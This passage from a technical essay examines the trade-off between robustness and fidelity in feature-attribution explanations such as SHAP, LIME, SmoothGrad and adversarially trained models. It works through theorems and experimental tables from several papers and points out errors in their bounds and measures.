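| LIME | 0.658 | 0.621 | 0.640 |

Fidelity is practically the same for both explainers, so SHAP's higher trust score comes entirely from robustness.

The fidelity term has a more basic fault. To compute it, the researchers replace the top-ranked features with their averages and measure the change in the prediction:

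F = 1 − |f(x) − f(x with the top features replaced)| / |f(x)|

(The original adds a tiny constant to the denominator.) According to the paper, a value near 1 means that replacing the features noticeably shifts the prediction, but in the formula F is 1 when the prediction doesn't change. The published numbers match the formula, since for most of the models they fall as the researchers replace more features.

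An explainer that always names one feature the model ignores would therefore get a perfect fidelity score when that feature is replaced. Its robustness score would also be perfect, so its trust score would be 1.

The error affects the paper's conclusions about its neural network. Replacing LIME's top three features changed the prediction by 1.6 percent on average, and replacing SHAP's changed it by 16 percent. The paper takes LIME's score of 0.984 as evidence that its top features are important to the network, and gives LIME a higher trust score than SHAP, 0.81 against 0.73. If the direction of the fidelity term is corrected, SHAP scores higher, at 0.47 against 0.43.

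### Comparing the two changes directly

A two-sided test would subtract instead of dividing. For an attribution that reports rates, it would compare the change in the attribution with the change in the gradient:

mismatch = ‖(Φ(f, y) − Φ(f, x)) − (∇f(y) − ∇f(x))‖

This grows when the explanation changes too much or too little. The table applies it to the rippled line between 0 and π/50.

| Explainer | Change in attribution | Output ratio | Mismatch |
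|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, 1 + 5 cos(50x) | −10 | 26.5 | 0 |
| Half the ripple, 1 + 2.5 cos(50x) | −5 | 22.7 | 5 |
| Constant 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Twice the ripple, 1 + 10 cos(50x) | −20 | 28.9 | 10 |

The output ratio ranks the constant first and the exact gradient third, while the mismatch ranks the gradient first and scores the constant and the exaggerated ripple as equally wrong.

A mismatch of 0 doesn't prove that an explanation is accurate. An explainer that always returned the gradient plus 3 would change exactly as the model does and be wrong by 3 everywhere. The test therefore also needs a measure of fidelity at x. By the triangle inequality, the mismatch can be no larger than the sum of the gradient errors at x and y, so an explainer that is accurate at both inputs passes automatically. Measuring fidelity throughout the neighbourhood, as robust infidelity does, would catch both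 explanations that vary wrongly and those that are off by a fixed amount. The mismatch helps distinguish between these two faults.

For larger input changes, the test can compare the change in the predicted fall in output, IᵀΦ, between x and y with the change in the actual fall. On the rippled line, with a perturbation of 0.01, the mismatch is 0.004 for the gradient and 0.096 for the constant explanation. With a perturbation of 1, it is about 10 for the gradient and only 0.05 for the constant explanation.

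This version also detects changes that neither the output nor the gradient reveals, such as when a decision tree rejects two similar applicants for different reasons. Whoever runs the test must still choose the perturbations and a way to measure distance. Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Methods via Geometric Alignment of Functional Distortions*, also judge faithfulness by how well an explanation aligns with its model. They criticise current tests for ignoring the geometry the model has learned, which suggests that Euclidean distance may be too crude for a neural network.

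## Can smoothing make an explanation both more robust and more faithful?

Smoothing replaces the attribution at an input with the average of the attributions at many nearby inputs. The averages for two neighbouring inputs cover almost the same points, so their smoothed attributions tend to be similar. Yeh and colleagues (2019) argue that smoothing can also lower infidelity, even though the average includes attributions that belong to other inputs, and conclude that there "need not exist a trade-off" between robustness and fidelity. However, Tan and Tian (2023) proved in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness* that SmoothGrad does face such a trade-off.

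The two sides disagree largely because they define fidelity differently. Smoothing tends to make an explanation worse at predicting the effect of very small input changes, but can make it better at predicting the effect of larger ones.

### How averaging limits max-sensitivity

A smoothed attribution is a weighted average:

Φ_k(f, x) = ∫ Φ(f, z) k(x, z) dz

The kernel k(x, z) is the weight given to the nearby input z, and the weights add up to 1. Φ can be any explainer. If Φ is the gradient and the weights follow a Gaussian centered at x, the result is SmoothGrad.

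Theorem 4.1 of Yeh and colleagues limits the max-sensitivity of the smoothed version:

SENS_MAX(Φ_k, f, x, r) ≤ ∫ SENS_MAX(Φ, f, z, r) k(x, z) dz

The right side is the original explainer's average max-sensitivity at the inputs around x. The proof has three steps:

1. Move x by an amount u, no larger than r. Every input in the average moves by u as well, so the smoothed attribution changes by the average of the individual changes, Φ(f, z + u) − Φ(f, z).
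2. The average of several changes is never longer than their average length, and it is shorter if they point in different directions.
3. Each individual change is at most the original max-sensitivity at z.

The first step works only if the weights move with the input, which Yeh and colleagues rely on but don't list as an assumption. Random noise added to the input meets this condition, but an average over an applicant's ten most similar past applicants doesn't, because a small change in the applicant can change who those ten are.

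The gradient of the rippled line from the earlier proof, f(x) = x + 0.1 sin(50x), varies between −4 and 6. Averaging it evenly over all points within 0.05 of the input gives approximately 1 + 1.2 cos(50x). This cuts max-sensitivity at x = 0 with a radius of 0.1 from 10 to 2.4. Theorem 4.1 guarantees only that it is at most 7.8, because the theorem doesn't account for how much opposite changes cancel.

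Smoothing can also raise the score at a particular input, because the theorem compares the smoothed explanation's score with the original's average score around x, not with the original's score at x. The lender that scores applicants by the higher of two risk ratings is an example. In the table, the radius is 0.05 and the gradient is averaged over changes of up to 0.2 in each rating.

| Ratings | Gradient | Max-sensitivity | Smoothed gradient | Max-sensitivity after smoothing |
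|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.00, 0.98) | (1, 0) | 1.41 | (0.55, 0.45) | 0.32 |
| (1.00, 0.80) | (1, 0) | 0 | (0.875, 0.125) | 0.22 |

Smoothing turns the sudden jump at equal ratings into a gradual change over a wider band. The first applicant's explanation becomes much more stable, but the second applicant, whose explanation was perfectly stable before, now falls inside the band.

The amount of smoothing from Gaussian noise depends on the noise's standard deviation, σ. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) proves an upper limit on how fast a SmoothGrad attribution can change. The limit is proportional to 1/σ², so doubling σ divides it by four. It is guaranteed to be lower than the plain gradient's limit only when σ exceeds a threshold, and protecting a larger neighbourhood requires more noise. These are worst-case limits, so less noise may still help in practice.

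### When averaging also lowers infidelity

Theorem 4.2 concerns fidelity. As before, F(x, I) = f(x) − f(x − I) is the actual fall in the output when the perturbation I is subtracted from the input. Suppose someone predicts the falls at x with the attribution of a random neighbour z. The mean squared error is

D = E[(IᵀΦ(f, z) − F(x, I))²]

averaged over both z and I. Yeh and colleagues compare two other quantities with D:

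C₁ = E[(F(z, I) − F(x, I))²] / D

C₂ = E[(IᵀΦ_k(f, x) − F(x, I))²] / D

Each constant is the largest value of its ratio over all inputs x. C₁ is small when the model's actual falls vary much less between neighbours than the explanation's predictions do. C₂ is never more than 1, and it is small when the neighbours' attributions err in opposite directions, so that averaging cancels the errors. The theorem is

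infidelity of Φ_k at x ≤ C₂ / (1 − 2√C₁) × average infidelity of Φ around x

If the factor in front is below 1, the smoothed explanation is more faithful than the original explanations around x are on average.

The paper's condition for the theorem, C₁ ≤ 1/√2, is wrong. At C₁ = 1/√2, or about 0.71, the denominator is −0.68, so the theorem would require a mean squared error to be negative. The denominator is positive only if C₁ is below 1/4. The version Yeh and colleagues published at NeurIPS has the same condition.

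A small change to the proof repairs it. The original argument discards a squared term that it could have kept. Let J be the average infidelity of Φ around x. The triangle inequality also holds for root mean squared errors, so

√D ≤ √J + √(C₁ · D)

and therefore D ≤ J / (1 − √C₁)². This replaces 1 − 2√C₁ with (1 − √C₁)², which is positive for every C₁ below 1. Smoothing then cannot give a higher infidelity than the average J as long as √C₁ + √C₂ ≤ 1.

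The rippled line meets this condition for large perturbations but not for small ones. If I is 1 or −1 and the smoothing again covers 0.05 on either side, C₁ is below 0.001 and C₂ is about 0.15, so their square roots add up to about 0.4. Smoothing then cuts infidelity at x = 0 from 25 to 1.5. If I is 0.01 or −0.01, C₁ is greater than 1 because the model's falls vary as much as the predictions, and smoothing raises infidelity at x = 0 from 0.000004 to 0.0013.

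The theorem explains why smoothing can help, but it is of little use for predicting whether smoothing will help, because the numerator of C₂ is the infidelity of the smoothed explanation. Anyone able to compute C₂ could measure that infidelity directly.

The comparison with the average around x can also mislead. Yeh and colleagues write that this average is usually very close to the original infidelity at x, but on the rippled line it sometimes isn't. At x = π/100 the gradient happens to be 1, and its infidelity for perturbations of 1 or −1 is almost 0, while the average around that point is about 15. Smoothing could make the explanation there much worse without violating the theorem. (In fact it leaves the attribution at 1.)

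### What smoothing did on image models

Yeh and colleagues tested smoothing on three image datasets. They averaged each attribution over 200 noisy copies of the image, changing every pixel by up to 0.2. The table gives scores before and after smoothing. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient that discards negative values as it works back through the network.

| Dataset | Explainer | Max-sensitivity | Infidelity |
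|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Gradient | 0.86 → 0.23 | 4.12 → 1.84 |
| MNIST | Integrated gradients, as rates | 0.77 → 0.22 | 2.75 → 1.52 |
| MNIST | Gradient times image | 0.56 → 0.28 | 2.38 → 1.89 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gradient times image | 1.15 → 1.15 | 15.99 → 13.94 |
| CIFAR-10 | Integrated gradients | 1.08 → 0.90 | 16.03 → 15.90 |
| ImageNet | Gradient times image | 1.16 → 0.59 | 0.25 → 0.24 |
| ImageNet | Integrated gradients | 0.93 → 0.48 | 0.24 → 0.23 |
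| ImageNet | Guided backpropagation times image | 1.09 → 0.41 | 0.15 → 0.15 |

The infidelity scores in the first two rows come from replacing the whole image with a noisy blank one, and those in the other rows come from removing square patches, so scores can't be compared between the two groups.

Yeh and colleagues report that smoothing improved both measures for every explainer on every dataset, although their table shows two ties. Fidelity improved a lot for the plain gradient on MNIST but negligibly on ImageNet. No smoothed explanation on ImageNet came close to the 0.04 infidelity of the attribution fitted to square patches, which was also the least robust.

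These results do not directly test Theorem 4.1, which doesn't cover attributions scaled to length 1. For a model with a single feature, scaling leaves only the attribution's sign. On the rippled line, the gradient goes from 6 at x = 0 to −4 at x = π/50, and the smoothed gradient goes from 2.2 to −0.2. Both change sign, so the scaled max-sensitivity is 2 with or without smoothing.

Scaling may also explain the tie on CIFAR-10. If the gradients at the 200 noisy copies pointed in almost unrelated directions, their average would be only about 7 percent as long as a typical gradient, and its direction would be largely random. Rescaling it to length 1 would restore most of the instability.

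The size of the benefit on MNIST is also uncertain. For the gradient times the image, smoothing halved max-sensitivity in the main table, from 0.56 to 0.28, but cut it by only about a fifth in an appendix table, from 2.32 to 1.82. The two tables must have used different settings, because attributions of length 1 cannot be more than 2 apart and so could not produce a score of 2.32.

Too much smoothing can make an explanation less faithful even as it becomes more robust. When Yeh and colleagues increased the smoothing radius for the MNIST gradient from 0.1 to 2.0, max-sensitivity decreased, but infidelity first fell and then gradually rose. If the pixel values ran from 0 to 1, a radius of 2 would add enough noise to hide the digit, and the averaged gradient would mostly describe how the network responds to noise.

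### The case that smoothing costs fidelity

Tan and Tian prove that the robustness of an explanation depends on the robustness of the model it explains. If the model is not robust, averaging its output over nearby inputs yields strictly more robust explanations. However, they argue that an explainer may become less faithful as it becomes more robust. They prove this for SmoothGrad and support it with tests on six explainers and four network architectures.

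Tan and Tian write that their argument holds for any model. That cannot mean smoothing always reduces fidelity, because a linear model has the same gradient everywhere, so averaging its gradients changes nothing.

Their measure of faithfulness can reduce to gradient error, according to Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues (2024) in *Directly Optimizing Explanations for Desired Properties*. The plain gradient scores perfectly on gradient error, so smoothing can only preserve that score or make it worse.

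A formula in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative* (2018) shows how far SmoothGrad departs from the gradient. For a smooth function of one variable it is

SmoothGrad ≈ f′(x) + (σ²/2) f‴(x) + (σ⁴/8) f⁽⁵⁾(x) + …

The extra terms contain higher derivatives of the model and grow with the noise. For f(x) = x³, the third derivative is 6 and all later ones are 0, so SmoothGrad is exactly 3x² + 3σ², which is the gradient plus a constant. Max-sensitivity is computed from differences between attributions, so the constant cancels and max-sensitivity stays the same at every radius. Gradient error, however, rises from 0 to 3σ². In this example, smoothing makes the explanation less faithful to small changes in the input without making it more robust.

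This accounts for an experimental result that Tadesse and colleagues describe as counterintuitive. They applied SmoothGrad to sums of cubes and varied the size of the neighbourhood it averages over. Robustness, which they measured by the weighted squared differences between explanations, did not depend on neighbourhood size. They also tried a different measure of faithfulness, which checks whether attributions multiplied by the input reproduce the model's output. The trend was similar for the cubic function but changed for a sine function.

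#### Stability across training sets

Ye and Farnia (2025), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, also report a trade-off between stability and fidelity. By stability they mean how little an explanation of the same image changes when one retrains the network on different data, rather than when the input changes. They note that this stability neither implies nor requires robustness to deliberate changes in the input.

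To measure it, they split ImageNet's training data into two separate sets of 500,000 images, trained a network on each, and compared the two networks' attributions for the same test images. They did the same on CIFAR-10. On both datasets, more smoothing brought the two networks' attributions closer together and moved them further from the unsmoothed versions.

They also compared the 500 most important pixels in the two networks' gradients at a noise level of 15 percent of the pixel range. Smoothing raised the overlap, measured as the number of shared pixels divided by the number in either set, from 0.061 to 0.122. The number of shared pixels rose from about 57 to about 109 out of 500, so the two explanations still disagreed about most of the top pixels. But for Grad-CAM, which highlights regions using a network's later layers, smoothing slightly reduced a measure of visual similarity, from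 0.872 to 0.846.

Ye and Farnia prove that their upper limit on instability falls to zero as σ grows. But if the model's output is bounded, the smoothed gradient also shrinks towards zero, so the explanation approaches the same list of zeros for every network, which is another version of the uninformative constant explanation.

Ye and Farnia's fidelity error is the distance between the smoothed and unsmoothed attributions. It is zero without smoothing and cannot be negative, so the experiment could not have found an improvement in fidelity. They prove that the error is at most proportional to σ√m, where m is the number of input features. The error measures how much smoothing changes the explanation, but whether the change makes it worse depends on what the explanation is for. They suggest that someone debugging a misclassification needs the original attribution, while a researcher looking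 for patterns in the world may prefer one that does not depend on which images the network was trained on.

#### A mask that survives noise

Lim, Lee and Kim use noisy copies differently in *Building Reliable Explanations of Unreliable Neural Networks*. Their explainer, RelEx, learns a single mask instead of averaging attributions. The mask has a number from 0 to 1 for each pixel, and it is learned so that the network still recognises the original class when any of the noisy copies is multiplied by the mask. A penalty on the sum of the mask's entries keeps the mask small.

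They measure robustness by how far one can move the image before the masked version loses its class. Their first theorem gives a minimum for this distance:

distance ≥ (c / ‖m‖₁) · 2 / (‖g(y) − g(x)‖ + 2‖g(x)‖)

Here ‖m‖₁ is the sum of the mask's entries, g is the gradient of the log probability of the class, y is the moved image, and c is how much the classification loss can rise before the class changes. If the other quantities stay the same, a smaller mask gives a larger guaranteed distance.

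Lim and colleagues argue that a smaller mask also makes the explanation less accurate, which would create a trade-off. The inequality they cite doesn't support this, because it sets an upper limit on the loss that rises with the size of the mask, so it also favours small masks. The trade-off must come from c. An empty mask hides the whole image, so the network can no longer recognise it and there is no safety margin left.

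One of their examples shows how this kind of robustness can conflict with fidelity to the model. A network gave the correct class of a photograph a probability of 0.986. A small adversarial change lowered this to below one in a billion. With the RelEx mask applied, the probability was 0.999 for both versions. With SmoothGrad's map as the mask, the probability fell from 0.846 to 0.516, and to 0.007 at the largest change tested.

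RelEx consistently found evidence for the correct class, which is useful for recovering that class. But the network no longer predicted that class for the altered photograph, so an explanation of its actual prediction would have to account for the wrong class.

### The size of the input change

On the rippled line, smoothing can reduce fidelity by one measure and improve it by another. The gradient at x = 0 is 6, and its average between x = -0.05 and x = 0.05 is 2.2. The table compares these two numbers with the line's true average slope over steps of different sizes from 0. It also includes the constant 1, which ignores the ripple.

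| Size of step | True average slope | Error of gradient | Error of smoothed gradient | Error of constant 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5.79 | 0.21 | 3.60 | 4.79 |
| 0.05 | 2.20 | 3.80 | 0 | 1.20 |
| 1 | 0.97 | 5.03 | 1.22 | 0.03 |

For a very small step, smoothing raises the gradient's error from almost 0 to 3.8. The earlier lower bound implies that no explainer with a max-sensitivity of 2.4 could have a smaller error at both 0 and π/50. For a step of 1, smoothing removes about three quarters of the gradient's error. The constant explainer has an even smaller error, because the ripple has little effect over that distance.

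The smoothed gradient is exact for a step of 0.05 because averaging the slope over an interval gives the total rise divided by the interval's length. If I is 0.05 or −0.05 with equal probability, the smoothed gradient has the least infidelity of any attribution at every input. For steps of 0.05 from 0, widening the averaging interval from zero to 0.05 on either side reduces the error from 3.80 to 0, but widening it to 0.1 on either side raises the error to 2.16. Yeh and colleagues found the same fall and rise on MNIST, though a network's curve may have a different cause.

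The same holds for Gaussian noise with any number of features. Let each feature's change have a standard deviation of σ. The formula for the attribution with the least infidelity becomes

Φ* = E[I (f(x) − f(x − I))] / σ²

Stein's lemma, a form of integration by parts, turns the right side into the average gradient E[∇f(x − I)], which is SmoothGrad with noise σ. This supports a related result. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) derives formulas for SmoothGrad and a variant of LIME and shows that the two converge. LIME fits a linear model to altered inputs, so the fitted slopes should match an average gradient over the same inputs.

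Infidelity is a quadratic function of the attribution, so any other attribution Φ has an infidelity of

infidelity of Φ = infidelity of SmoothGrad + σ² ‖Φ − SmoothGrad‖²

If Φ is the plain gradient, the last term contains the distance between the smoothed and unsmoothed maps. Ye and Farnia treat that distance as SmoothGrad's error, while under infidelity at scale σ it is the gradient's error. Both measures are legitimate, but they measure fidelity to input changes of different sizes.

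Yeh and colleagues support smoothing with a toy example that also depends on large steps. For two features a and b, let n be the distance |a − b| rounded down to a whole number. (Their formula omits the rounding, but their numbers require it.) The function is

f(a, b) = max(a, b) − n/2 if n is even

f(a, b) = min(a, b) + (n + 1)/2 if n is odd

At (20, 11.9) the output is 16 and the gradient is (1, 0), while at (20, 12.1) the output is 16.1 and the gradient is (0, 1). As b increases from 11.9, the output alternates between staying flat and rising with a slope of 1. The gradient averaged over a very large region is close to (0.5, 0.5) for every input.

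Yeh and colleagues call the gradient at (20, 11.9) unfaithful because it gives b no importance, yet raising b to 15.9 increases the output to 18. The smoothed gradient correctly predicts this rise of 2. But if b rises by only 0.05, the output stays at 16, as the gradient predicts, while the smoothed gradient wrongly predicts a rise of 0.025. So smoothing can improve both robustness and fidelity if the user cares about changes that span several steps of the staircase.

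#### When matching the size is not enough

SmoothGrad can fail at every noise scale if the model's output jumps. The lender's penalty of 4 points above 80 percent utilization has a gradient of 0 on both sides of the threshold. SmoothGrad averages these zeros, so its attribution for the penalty is always 0, which is perfectly robust but misses the penalty. Stein's lemma doesn't apply, because the gradient leaves out the jump. At 79 percent utilization, with noise of 5 percentage points, the attribution with the least infidelity is about 0.31 points of risk score per percentage point. Averaging the model's outputs before taking the gradient gives this attribution, as does fitting a linear model to the outputs, as LIME does.

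For models without jumps, averaging the gradients gives the same result as taking the gradient of the averaged model. Mehrpanah (2025), in *On the Complexity Faithfulness Trade off of Gradient Based Explanations*, accordingly describes SmoothGrad as creating a surrogate that lacks the network's rapid variations. On the rippled line, the surrogate is approximately x + 0.024 sin(50x). SmoothGrad gives the surrogate's exact gradient, but the output the user received came from the original model.

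The direction of the changes matters as well as their size. The ImageNet experiment measured infidelity by removing square patches, while SmoothGrad changed each pixel independently. Random changes to neighbouring pixels mostly cancel out, so we learn little from them about what happens when an entire patch disappears. This probably explains why smoothing barely lowered infidelity there, while the attribution fitted to patch removals did much better.

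A researcher who wants smoothing to improve fidelity should therefore choose the relevant input changes before the noise level. Otherwise, they can always find a perturbation size that makes the smoothed explanation look better than the original. For a lender, the relevant changes might be corrections of plausible errors in an applicant's record. The lender could measure infidelity for those corrections at several noise levels, on neighbouring applicants as well as the original one, to see whether any amount of smoothing helps.

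## Does training a smoother model remove the conflict?

Smoothing averages a model's explanations and leaves the model unchanged. Developers can instead train a model that behaves similarly at nearby inputs, so that its explanations need to change less between them. The earlier lower bound still applies to such a model. At two neighbouring inputs, the gradient errors of an explainer with max-sensitivity S add up to at least G − S, where G is the distance between the model's gradients at those inputs. But G can be far smaller for a smoother model, and for a linear model it is 0.

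### Curvature limits both scores

Curvature is the rate at which the gradient changes as the input moves. If the curvature is at most L throughout the neighbourhood of radius r, the gradient explanation's max-sensitivity is at most L · r, by the earlier bound on a smooth model's gradient.

Curvature also limits infidelity. The gradient predicts the output along a straight line, and the true output bends away from that line by at most L‖I‖²/2 for a perturbation I. Squaring this and averaging over I gives

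infidelity of the gradient ≤ (L²/4) · E‖I‖⁴

as long as L also covers every input between x and x − I. Yeh and colleagues derive this limit with L²/2 in place of L²/4, which is valid but twice as large as necessary. Halving the curvature halves the limit on max-sensitivity and quarters the limit on infidelity.

The rippled line f(x) = x + 0.1 sin(50x) has a curvature of up to 250. If training shrinks the ripple to a tenth of its height, no output changes by more than 0.09, but the maximum curvature falls to 25. At x = 0, the gradient's max-sensitivity with a radius of 0.1 falls from 10 to 1, and its infidelity for perturbations of 1 or −1 falls from 25 to 0.25. Explaining the new model requires less compromise between robustness and faithfulness because there is less ripple to describe.

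These limits don't cover the jumps in a ReLU network's gradient, so Yeh and colleagues analyse networks built from softplus units, a smooth approximation. Their formula for the limit on max-sensitivity takes a quarter of the squared size of each layer's weights and multiplies the results together. The formula is correct for one layer but not for two. With every weight equal to 1, two layers compute ln(2 + eˣ), whose curvature reaches 1/4, above the formula's limit of 1/16. Smaller weights tend to reduce curvature, but the formula can't guarantee a particular score.

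### SHAP depends on the slope of the output

SHAP and occlusion compare outputs instead of taking derivatives, so their robustness depends on how fast the output changes. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (Khan, Hill and colleagues, 2024) measures both as probabilities over pairs of inputs drawn from the data that are no more than r apart. An explainer's astuteness is the probability that its attributions for the two inputs differ by at most λ times the distance between the inputs. The corresponding property of the model is the probability that its outputs differ by at most K times that distance.

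If the model stays within K with probability 1 − α, their theorem for explainers that remove one feature at a time gives an astuteness of at least 1 − α at

λ = 2K√d

where d is the number of features. Occlusion's attribution for a feature is the difference between two outputs. Each can change by K times the distance, which accounts for the 2, and combining d features adds the √d. SHAP has the same λ, but the guaranteed probability may be lower. For RISE, which averages the model's output over random masks that keep a given feature, λ is K√d, but the proof requires the slope limit to hold for every pair.

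For the two-ratings model max(x₁, x₂), K is 1, so the guarantee for SHAP is a λ of 2.83, and SHAP's actual Lipschitz constant is 1.14. The model's gradient, however, can jump by 1.41 between arbitrarily close inputs. Limiting a model's slope can therefore make SHAP robust without making the gradient robust.

However, SHAP and occlusion also run the model on inputs with features removed, which may resemble no real data. Suppose every real applicant has some income and gets the same risk score, but the model would add 4 points for an applicant with no income and utilization above 80 percent. Occlusion then attributes −4 to income at 81 percent utilization and 0 at 79 percent, although the model is flat on real applicants. Khan and colleagues account for removed features in the SHAP theorem by making an assumption about the data. This example shows that the theorem for removing one feature also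 needs such an assumption, although they write that it does not.

In their main experiment, they trained a four-layer network with a strong limit, a weak limit or no limit on how much each layer could amplify a change. For all three explainers, astuteness reached 1 at a smaller λ when the limit was stronger. Scale could explain part of this, since halving a model's outputs halves K and every SHAP value without changing which features matter.

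They also checked the guaranteed minimum on seven datasets with four kinds of classifier, and measured astuteness was always above it. The average gap ranged from 0.003 to 0.761 across combinations of dataset and classifier, so the guarantee is sometimes very loose. For this test they set r to the median distance between training points, which counts half of all pairs as neighbours.

### What adversarial training changes

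Penalising curvature directly takes a lot of computation. Adversarial training is a common substitute. At each step, the developer searches for a small change to the input that raises the model's error as much as possible, then trains on the altered input. Yeh and colleagues connect this to curvature with an upper limit for two-class models, where ε is the size of the allowed change:

adversarial loss ≤ ordinary loss + ε · (size of gradient) + (ε²/2) · (largest curvature within ε)

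with every term averaged over the data. If each pixel may change by up to ε, the size of the gradient here means the sum of its absolute entries. Penalising such a sum tends to push small entries to zero. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) uses an implicit penalty of this type to explain why adversarially trained models have sparse saliency maps.

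Yeh and colleagues infer that reducing the adversarial loss also reduces the gradient and the curvature, but the inequality doesn't prove this. It shows that a small gradient and low curvature guarantee an adversarial loss close to the ordinary loss, but a model can have a low adversarial loss without them. For example, if a model scores an input of the positive class at 20 + 0.1 sin(50x), its loss is about two billionths at every nearby input, while the gradient of the score ranges between −5 and 5.

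The case for adversarial training therefore rests on experiments. Yeh and colleagues compared an ordinary MNIST network with an adversarially trained one:

| Explainer | Max-sensitivity | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2.32 → 0.21 | 2.42 → 0.36 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.05 → 0.16 | 1.78 → 0.21 |
| SHAP | 0.35 → 0.23 | 1.20 → 0.14 |
| Attribution fitted to square patches | 0.24 → 0.11 | 0.46 → 0.06 |

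Both scores improved for every explainer, but the sizes of the improvements are harder to interpret. The gradients were not scaled to length 1, as the 2.32 shows, so shorter gradients alone would lower the score.

Infidelity has a similar problem because it is measured in squared units of output. An otherwise identical network with outputs 2.8 times smaller would have about an eighth of the infidelity with every explainer. The observed reductions ranged from 6.7-fold to 8.6-fold and were about as large for the attribution fitted to patches, which uses no derivatives, as for the gradient. So some of the gain may come from smaller outputs. Dividing infidelity by the average squared change in output would remove this effect.

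### Training for a stable ranking

Users often see only the few features with the highest attributions. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Training for Stable Explanation for Free*, point out that even a small change in an attribution can change which features are at the top. Their method, R2ET, adds two terms to the training loss. One rewards wide gaps between the gradient entries of the top k features and those of the rest, and the other penalises curvature.

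They prove that a top feature cannot fall below another feature if the input moves by less than the gap between their gradient entries divided by the fastest rate at which that gap can change. In the loan formula 4x₁x₂ + 3x₃ + 2.5x₄, the refused applicant's gradient is (4, 4, 3, 2.5). The gap between credit history and delinquency is 1 and changes by at most 4 per unit of input, so any move shorter than 0.25 preserves their order. At a utilization of 0.75, credit history's entry falls to 3, the same as delinquency's.

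The researchers then attacked the explanations of trained models with small input changes chosen to displace the top k features without changing the prediction. For six of the eight datasets, the table gives the percentage of those features that stayed in the top k. The first three datasets are tabular and use k = 8, and the others use k = 50.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Curvature penalty only | Gap reward only | R2ET (both) |
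|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 87.6 | 87.1 | 97.5 | 92.1 |
| Bank | 83.0 | 78.4 | 100.0 | 80.4 |
| COMPAS | 84.2 | 82.6 | 91.0 | 92.0 |
| MNIST | 59.0 | 85.2 | 82.8 | 85.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 66.5 | 77.1 | 67.3 | 75.0 |
| ADHD (brain networks) | 45.5 | 58.2 | 60.7 | 71.6 |

Penalising curvature alone helped on the images and brain networks but made the ranking slightly less stable on all three tabular datasets, probably because the penalty also narrowed the gaps between features. A fast form of adversarial training against attacks on the ranking did worse than ordinary training on four of the eight datasets.

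On COMPAS, the curvature at an input had a correlation of only 0.06 with the number of steps the attack needed to displace a top feature. The average gap between features near the input, which the researchers call thickness, had a correlation of 0.89. That figure is somewhat circular, because they measured thickness on inputs found by an attack. When they used inputs with random noise instead, the correlation was 0.31.

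R2ET did not obviously reduce fidelity. On all six datasets with results, removing the top features changed the R2ET model's predictions more than the ordinary model's, as desired. Keeping only the top features preserved predictions slightly less well on the three tabular datasets. However, these scores compare different models, and R2ET affects what a model relies on. Each training step encourages the model to keep the feature ranking from the step before, which may entrench features that it happened to rely on early.

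### Does a robust classifier have robust explanations?

*Are Classification Robustness and Explanation Robustness Really Strongly Correlated?* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2024) challenges the belief, shared by Tan and Tian, that a robust model gives robust explanations. In the paper's test, an attacker alters an image so that its explanation resembles that of a target image. The score is the distance between the two explanations after the attack, and a larger distance counts as more robust.

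They added a term to adversarial training that, depending on the version, penalises or rewards changes in the explanation under random noise. These are the results for a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, with the gradient times the input as the explanation and distances in units of 10⁻⁷. The share in the fourth column is the distance after the attack divided by the distance before it.

| Training | Distance before attack | Distance after attack | Share remaining | Accuracy under attack |
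|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 14.0 | 6.1 | 44% | 0% |
| Adversarial | 32.0 | 21.9 | 68% | 29.1% |
| Adversarial, changes penalised | 12.0 | 8.0 | 67% | 29.7% |
| Adversarial, changes rewarded | 70.2 | 36.3 | 52% | 29.3% |

The three adversarially trained models classify altered images about equally well, but the distances after the attack range from 8.0 to 36.3. Chen, Huang and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of robustness are not inherently linked.

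But their measure is a poor guide to robustness. It gives the top rank to the model they trained to change its explanations under noise, even though max-sensitivity would be expected to penalise that model. The model scores well because its explanations were so far apart to begin with. It is less robust than the model trained with the penalty when judged by the share of the distance that remains.

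The same problem affects an experiment in which the researchers gradually increased the weight on adversarial robustness for a smaller network. The distance after the attack rose from 6.2 to 11.6, but the share of the starting distance that remained rose only from 60 to 62 percent. The researchers themselves attribute the higher scores to the larger starting distance.

Their conclusion is still right in principle. Accuracy under attack depends only on whether the attack changes the predicted label, and the example with a score of 20 plus a ripple shows that the gradient can reverse even when no attack can change the label.

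### More stable by one measure, less by another

In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (March 2026), Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi found that adversarial training can seem to improve and worsen robustness at the same time. They trained networks on FMNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and ImageNette (a ten-class subset of ImageNet). After adversarial training, saliency maps for clean and noisy copies of an image looked more alike, but relative output stability got worse. This score is the relative change in the attribution divided by the change in the logits, and lower is better. The table gives it for the gradient. In the last column, the researchers also blurred the values in an early layer of the network.

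| Dataset | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMNIST | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| ImageNette | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

Bhusal and colleagues interpret the increase as a real drawback, because explanations may fluctuate even when the logits hardly change. But a smaller denominator, the change in the logits, could produce the same increase, and adversarial training is meant to make the output respond less to small input changes. If the relative change in the attribution stayed the same, logit changes that were 16 percent smaller on FMNIST, 9 percent smaller on CIFAR-10 and 5 percent smaller on ImageNette would account for the entire increase.

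The relative output stability score divides the relative change in the explanation by the change in the logit. For small input changes, the relative change in the gradient is roughly proportional to curvature divided by slope, and the change in the logit is proportional to slope, so the gradient's score grows with curvature divided by the square of the slope. If training halves both curvature and slope, the gradient's score doubles, even though its max-sensitivity is halved and its relative change stays about the same.

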